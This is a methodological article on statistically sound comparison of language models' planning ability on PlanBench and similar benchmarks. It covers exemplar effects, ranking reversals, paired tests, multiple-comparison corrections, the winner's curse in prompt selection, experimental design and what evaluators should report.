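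Exemplars do not consistently lower R1's scores. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had R1 sort Amazon reviews into five levels from negative to positive, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no exemplars to 91.3% with 30. This task differs from planning because the boundary between a mildly positive and a very positive review is partly a convention, and labelled examples are a natural way to convey it. Blocksworld has no such conventions once the prompt has stated the rules.

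R1 may do worse on reasoning problems when given exemplars because they make the prompt unlike those used to train its forerunner, R1-Zero, although the paper doesn't test this explanation. DeepSeek's training prompts for R1-Zero contained a short instruction to reason, followed by the question, with no solved problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues note that OpenAI gave similar advice in 2024, when it told users to keep prompts for o1 "simple and direct". They connect this advice with o1-preview's tendency not to follow explicit formatting rules.

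Both pieces of advice concern models that have since been replaced, and a developer's current guide may differ. Such advice is also meant to help users get good answers, so it is more relevant to a model's best performance than to its ability to plan from rules. An evaluator can use it to write a fair zero-shot prompt, but should still measure how exemplars affect scores.

### Ceilings and floors

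Repeating the 2024 comparison on today's models would often reveal little, because the instances are now too easy. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% without planning software on Mystery Blocksworld, which nearly every model had failed two years earlier.

When a model scores 97% without an exemplar, adding one can raise the score by at most 3 points. Even if the exemplar prevented half of the remaining failures, the score would rise only to 98.5%. With 600 instances, the standard error of that 1.5-point gain would be about 0.9 points, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that the exemplar had helped. A fall from 97% to 87% would be easy to detect, because it is more than six standard errors. An evaluator can therefore detect harm from exemplars when scores are near 100%, but hardly ever a benefit. The reverse is true when scores are near zero.

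Some recent models score well below the ceiling. In the same study, GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld and 7.3% on an obfuscated version of Logistics. Yet the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged about 77% over four PlanBench domains, including these two. This suggests that the scores depended on settings, such as how much reasoning each model did, as well as on ability. An evaluator has to run a model in its intended settings to find out whether a test is too easy for it.

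Testing larger instances is the simplest way to leave room for scores to improve. o1-preview solved 97.8% of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld instances but only 26 of 110 with 6 to 20 blocks. The competition domains in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* are harder still, although a model can score near the maximum in some of them even when its overall score is much lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% overall, but it solved all 45 tasks in Spanner and 44 of 45 in Childsnack, so further help could hardly raise its scores there. It solved only 16 tasks in Rovers and 15 in Sokoban. Without Spanner and Childsnack, its overall score is 58%.

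Forty-five tasks are too few to measure an effect within one domain. For a model that solves about a third of them, the standard error of the effect is about 10 points, so even a 15-point effect could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes about 560 tasks if the score is near 50%, or fewer if most tasks have the same outcome under both prompts. The evaluator can first run a short trial on separate instances to find the sizes at which the model solves roughly 30% to 70% without exemplars, then generate the full set at those sizes and run every task under both prompts.

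## Comparing models fairly

On PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld instances, the choice of prompt decides which of two models looks like the better planner. With one exemplar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 346 instances and Llama 3.1 405B solved 284, so Claude led by 10.3 percentage points. Without the exemplar, Claude solved 329 and Llama 376, so Llama led by 7.8 points. An evaluator who ran only one of the two prompts would not have known that the other reverses the ranking.

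Valmeekam and colleagues tested ten models with and without an exemplar, and eight of the 45 pairs of models change order when the exemplar is removed. Most of the eight are close. Only two have a lead of more than two standard errors in both conditions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet versus Llama 3.1 405B and, barely, Gemini 1.5 Pro versus Llama 3 70B.

### The difference between two exemplar effects

The exemplar raised Claude's score by 2.8 points and lowered Llama's by 15.3, so their exemplar effects differ by 18.2 points. Adding the two leads together gives the same number. If the four runs are independent, the standard error of this difference combines the standard errors of the two effects:

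√(2.9² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points.

The difference is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Searching 45 pairs for the largest reversal will turn up some flukes, but this reversal would remain significant after correcting for the number of pairs.

The results don't establish that the exemplar hurt GPT-4o more than GPT-4. GPT-4o did 7.2 points worse with the exemplar and GPT-4 did 0.7 points worse, a difference of 6.5 points with a standard error of 3.8. GPT-4o's loss is more than two standard errors and GPT-4's is well within chance, but comparing the models requires testing the difference between their losses, not just whether each loss is significant.

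Percentage points can also mislead when the models start from different scores. Suppose exemplars raise model A's score from 50% to 60% and model B's from 90% to 95%. Model A gained more points, but its failures fell by only a fifth, while model B's fell by half. Which model benefited more depends on the measure, so the evaluator should report all four scores. This problem doesn't arise with Claude and Llama, because one model's score rose and the other's fell.

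### Pairing the instances

The standard error of 4.0 points treats the four runs as independent. Pairing the results can reduce it, as it can for a single model's exemplar effect. A five-block problem that needs 16 actions is probably hard for both models. When two models tend to succeed and fail on the same instances, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) expresses this with the formula

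Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), grows as the models' results become more alike, and the variance of the difference shrinks accordingly.

To pair exemplar effects, the evaluator needs four results for each instance. Let a₁ be 1 if model A solves the instance with the exemplar and 0 if it fails, let a₀ be its result without the exemplar, and let b₁ and b₀ be the same for model B. Then calculate

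d = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀).

The average of d over all instances is the difference between the two exemplar effects, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If each pair of the four sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for Claude and Llama would fall from 4.0 points to about 2.9. Doubling the number of instances would reduce it by about the same amount.

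For two models under a single prompt, the usual paired test is McNemar's. In this invented example, models A and B attempt the same 100 instances without exemplars:

| | B solves it | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 48 | 18 | 66 |
| A fails | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Model A scores 66% and model B scores 54%. A paired test of this difference uses only the 24 instances on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, each of these instances would be like a coin toss. Model A solved 18 of them, and the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be 2.3%.

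An approximation is enough when there are many disagreements. With b instances that only model A solves and c that only model B solves, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here the statistic is 11²/24, or 5.04, which gives a probability of about 2.5%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, uses the exact coin-toss calculation below 25 disagreements and the approximation above that.

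An evaluator who ignored the pairing would calculate a standard error of 6.9 points for the 12-point difference. The probability would then be about 8%, and the same results would look inconclusive.

### When there are many comparisons

Ten models form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of those pairs would look different by luck even if all the models were equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes analysing all the models together, with terms for the difficulty of each question and for groups of related questions. In a test of six open models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, claims about which model ranked higher held up only when the analysis both accounted for the models answering the same questions and corrected for the number of comparisons. In planning, a model's results on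 problems from the same domain tend to be similar, so 45 tasks in each of eight domains provide less information about planning in general than 360 independent tasks would.

A correction can be very demanding when the test is small. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared six zero-shot ways of prompting four older models on 40 solvable tasks in five domains, with the same task descriptions and output format. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 57.5% to 77.5%. It solved nine tasks it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. A split that uneven would have a probability of about 2% if the change in prompt made no difference.

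But this was one of 20 such comparisons. The researchers used the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of 20 probabilities to be below 5%/20, or 0.25%. Even if GPT-4o had lost no tasks, it would have needed to gain at least ten, or 25 points, to meet that threshold. No improvement in the study met it. The researchers point out that some improvements may still be genuine, and a 20-point gain that misses the threshold looks more like a sign of too few tasks than of a useless prompt.

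### Which prompt should each model get?

The evaluator can give every model the same prompt, give each model its best prompt, or report every model's score both with and without exemplars. Applied to Claude and Llama, these rules lead to different conclusions:

| Rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, one exemplar | 57.7% | 47.3% | Claude leads by 10.3 points |
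| Same prompt, no exemplar | 54.8% | 62.7% | Llama leads by 7.8 points |
| Each model's better prompt | 57.7% | 62.7% | Llama leads by 5.0 points |
| Both settings reported | 57.7% and 54.8% | 47.3% and 62.7% | The leader depends on the exemplar |

Using the same prompt for every model gives them all the same information and prevents anyone from tuning the prompt to favour one of them, but the wording may still happen to suit one model better. Removing the exemplars doesn't solve this, because zero-shot prompts differ too. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite beat GPT-4o mini by 25.0% to 12.5% when the models were asked directly for a plan, but lost by 22.5% to 27.5% when they were asked to reason first. With 40 tasks, these gaps are five tasks and two tasks, so the reversal may be luck.

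Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used larger samples in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, though not on planning. They tested six models on seven sets of questions with five kinds of prompt. When each model got its best prompt, the rankings changed on five of the seven sets. On medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt, but with their best prompts Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%. Most of the average improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the mean score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Automatic searches that also added as many as three exemplars reached 66.3%, so in that study asking for reasoning helped much more than adding exemplars. o3-mini gained least, possibly because it is a reasoning model and already worked step by step without being asked.

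The case for giving each model its best prompt is that developers do this in practice. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that someone choosing a model for an application should compare the models after tuning. They tuned the instructions for five models on eight datasets and measured how well the old and new rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (unchanged). The average was 0.23, which means nearly four in ten pairs of models changed order. They ran each search only once, so they can't tell how many of these changes in order a second search would have repeated. Tuning also changed the order of newer models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two other models on chess puzzles and overtook both.

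Tuned prompts are useful for measuring a model's best performance. To compare how well models plan from rules, the evaluator can still tune the prompt for each model, but only among prompts without exemplars. Every model should get the same number of candidate prompts and the same tuning instances.

Using different rules for different models is worse than using any one rule for all of them. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. It found that the rankings changed when one model got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, and noted that a developer could do this without intending to cheat.

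Reporting both settings is the best default. It doubles the number of runs, but it lets readers pick the score that fits their purpose and see any reversal in the models' ranking. The choice of setting may hardly matter for models whose scores are far apart. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that average success ranged from 17% to 61% across models but only from 28% to 48% across ways of prompting.

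### Why the best of several scores is too high

Choosing each model's best prompt by its score on the test itself tends to overstate the model's performance, because the highest score is probably due partly to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose that a model would solve half of all instances with any of several equally good prompts. On average, the best observed score would then exceed 50% by this much:

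| Prompts tried | Test of 100 instances | Test of 600 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |

These figures assume the model's successes under different prompts are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess would be about 70% as large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of calculation by choosing among rewritten prompts on sets of 8 to 256 questions and scoring them on 600 others. The inflation was about as large as expected from random noise.

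The bias distorts comparisons most when developers try more prompts on one model than on another. A developer who tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's could gain nearly four percentage points on a 600-instance test from luck alone.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the problem with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions used to pick it, the result was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Not all of this excess is the winner's curse, because the reference is a weighted average over several good prompts, and a single winning prompt can be genuinely better than that average. In the setting with the 3.1-point excess, a winner chosen on half of the questions and scored on the other half was still 1.5 points above the reference, so perhaps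 half of the excess was bias.

Evaluators need separate instances for choosing a prompt and for testing the model, even though trying out prompts doesn't train the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that when evaluators choose a prompt using the test, their choice depends on random variation in the test scores.

The remedy is to choose each model's prompt on one set of instances, fix it, and then run all the models on the same new set. Aali and colleagues did most of this. Their automatic searches never used the test questions, but they took the highest of the five test scores as each model's best. Taking the highest score could add one or two points on sets of about 1,000 questions. That is too little to explain the 13.6-point change on medical calculations, but enough to matter on MMLU-Pro, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet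 went from 0.8 points behind o3-mini to 2.2 points ahead.

### A structured prompt tested with one exemplar

A comparison is hard to interpret when two things change at once, as a result on PlanBench shows. In *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*, Goh, Kos and Goel (2026) replaced the benchmark's plain description of the domain with a structured one. Their format, Task-Method-Knowledge, comes from research on teaching and on programs that explain their own behaviour. Written as JSON, it lists the goals, the procedure for achieving each one, and the concepts involved. The table shows the percentage of instances solved with the plain description and then with the structured one.

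| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 → 39.7 | 0 → 3.8 | 0 → 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 → 45.3 | 0 → 5.5 | 0.8 → 4.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.7 → 57.0 | 19.1 → 16.8 | 9.3 → 27.0 |
| o1 | 95.7 → 98.5 | 74.3 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 97.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 92.5 → 99.0 |

With random names, o1 trailed GPT-5 by 61 points under the plain description and by less than 2 under the structured one. Goh and colleagues suggest that the structure steers a model away from ordinary language and towards the kind of symbol handling it learned from code.

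However, every structured prompt included one exemplar, while the plain scores are supposed to be the better of zero-shot and one-shot results. The researchers give three reasons for thinking that this mismatch is harmless:

- Earlier PlanBench results used both kinds of prompt, so they compared against the higher score to be strict. The exemplar also let them get the expected output format with fewer instructions.
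- With plain descriptions, zero-shot prompts usually did better than one-shot prompts, both in published results and in their own samples.
- The exemplar was random and not tailored to the query.

The strict baseline provides a good but limited argument. If o1's plain one-shot score was no higher than 31.5%, then changing the description while keeping an exemplar raised its score by at least 65.8 points, which the exemplar alone can't explain.

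But Goh and colleagues also conclude that the gains come from the structure and not from the exemplar. This doesn't follow, because an exemplar that adds nothing to a plain description could still add a lot to a structured one, for instance by showing how a procedure in JSON becomes a line in a plan. Their own remark about the output format implies that the exemplar was useful. Using a random exemplar does little to rule this out, because any Blocksworld exemplar shows the alternation of lifting and placing. When the names are random strings, it also shows how to use them in a plan.

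The missing test is the structured description without an exemplar:

| | Plain description | Structured description |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplar | Tested | Not reported |
| One exemplar | Tested on samples | 97.3% |

If o1 scored about 97% in the missing condition, the structure would be enough by itself. If it scored about 31%, the structure would work only with the exemplar. The zero-shot prompt would need written format instructions, which would also have to be added to the other three prompts.

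On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 3.8% with the structured prompt, compared with a plain baseline of 0. But Valmeekam and colleagues had measured 4.3% with one exemplar, so the apparent gain disappears if the better of the two published results is used as the baseline.

Goh and colleagues also wrote new software to extract plans from answers with random names. It accepts stray symbols and extra words such as "object" and "from". If o1's 31.5% with random names came from the older software, some of its gain could come from correct plans that used to count as format errors. One reason to suspect this is that o1 did much better than its predecessor o1-preview on Mystery Blocksworld (74.3% against 52.8%) but worse with random names (31.5% against 37.3%). Running the new software on both sets of answers would show how much of the gain came from the change in software.

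### A full design

A study that compares models should vary the number of exemplars, their similarity to the query, the names and the problem size separately. The base condition could use ordinary names, medium-sized problems and exemplars drawn at random. Each row of the table then changes one thing:

| What changes | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exemplars | 0, 1, 5 and 20 | 4 |
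| Similarity | 5 exemplars whose plans resemble the query's | 1 |
| Names | Two sets of new names, each with 0 and 5 exemplars | 4 |
| Problem size | Shorter and longer plans, each with 0 and 5 exemplars | 4 |

With 300 instances per run, this takes 3,900 answers from each model. Testing every combination would take 63 runs and 18,900 answers. The smaller design can still show whether exemplars help more with unfamiliar names or with longer plans. Evaluators who want to know whether exemplars help most when the names are unfamiliar and the plans are long should add that combination.

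Three hundred instances are too few for the main comparison. If the scores are near 50% and the correlations near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two models' exemplar effects is about 4 points. Using 1,000 instances for the two main runs (0 and 5 exemplars in the base condition) reduces it to about 2.2 points. The evaluator should specify this comparison before seeing any results and treat the others as exploratory.

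The exemplars need as much care as the queries. If the effect varies from one set of exemplars to another with a standard deviation τ, and the evaluator uses m sets, the standard error becomes

√(s² + τ²/m),

where s is the standard error from the instances alone. For example, if s is 3 points and τ is 8, a single set gives a standard error of 8.5 points and ten sets give 3.9.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *EffiReason-Bench*, which tests mathematics, common sense and logic. To eliminate random variation, they chose one list of exemplars for each dataset and number of exemplars, and reused it for every model and method. This makes the comparisons even but only hides the variation, since another list might have produced a different ranking. The number of exemplars did change some rankings. On common-sense questions, a method in which the model outlines its answer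 before filling it in was less accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting when the prompts had no exemplars, but more accurate when they had four or more.

It's better to draw about ten sets of exemplars and assign each to a tenth of the queries, which adds no runs. Half of the queries in each group can get the exemplars in one order and the rest in the reverse order. For each query, every model must get the same exemplars in the same order. For the similarity condition, the evaluator should choose exemplars by comparing them with a known correct plan. Comparing them with the model's own first attempt, as Zhao and colleagues did to raise scores, would give each model different exemplars.

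The choice of test instances can also undermine the comparison. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) urge people who test language models to adopt the planning community's established methods. In a 2026 version of the paper, Katz and colleagues warn that problem generators can produce instances that differ only in the names of objects, so a renamed copy of the query can end up among the exemplars. They also warn that problems can look larger without being harder. If a Blocksworld instance has 20 blocks but its plan has at most ten actions, only five blocks can move. The length of the shortest plan is therefore a better measure of size than the number of blocks.

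Katz and colleagues doubt that misleading or meaningless names give a reliable test of language models. This is a good reason to report results with such names separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

### What to report

Readers also need many details unrelated to exemplars. Katz and colleagues ask for time limits, computing resources and the number of calls to the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend reporting costs and types of failure, testing on some problems that have no solution, and stating whether the model writes a whole plan at once or acts step by step. Whether it plans or acts step by step can change a score a great deal. Their best system that wrote whole plans solved 77.5% of the tasks, while their best that acted step by step solved 40%.

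A report on a comparison between models could follow this template:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Question | Planning from rules, learning from demonstrations or best performance; the main comparison, named in advance |
| Models | Exact versions, test dates, reasoning settings and output limits |
| Instances | Domains, names, number, shortest plan lengths and source |
| Procedure | Whole plan or one action at a time; number of attempts; any tools or feedback |
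| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, with and without exemplars |
| Exemplars | Number, source, similarity to the queries, sets and orders |
| Choice of prompts | How many candidates each model got, and on which instances |
| Scoring | Parser, validator, format errors, refusals and wrong claims that no plan exists |
| Cost | Tokens and price per instance |
| Raw results | Each model's result on every instance under every prompt |

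The scores can go in a table of their own. For Claude and Llama on PlanBench, it would begin like this:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with one exemplar | 346 of 600 (57.7%) | 284 of 600 (47.3%) | +10.3 points |
| Solved without | 329 of 600 (54.8%) | 376 of 600 (62.7%) | −7.8 points |
| Exemplar effect | +2.8 points | −15.3 points | +18.2 points |
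| Standard error of the effect, if runs are independent | 2.9 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Solved only with the exemplar | Needs raw results | Needs raw results | |
| Solved only without it | Needs raw results | Needs raw results | |
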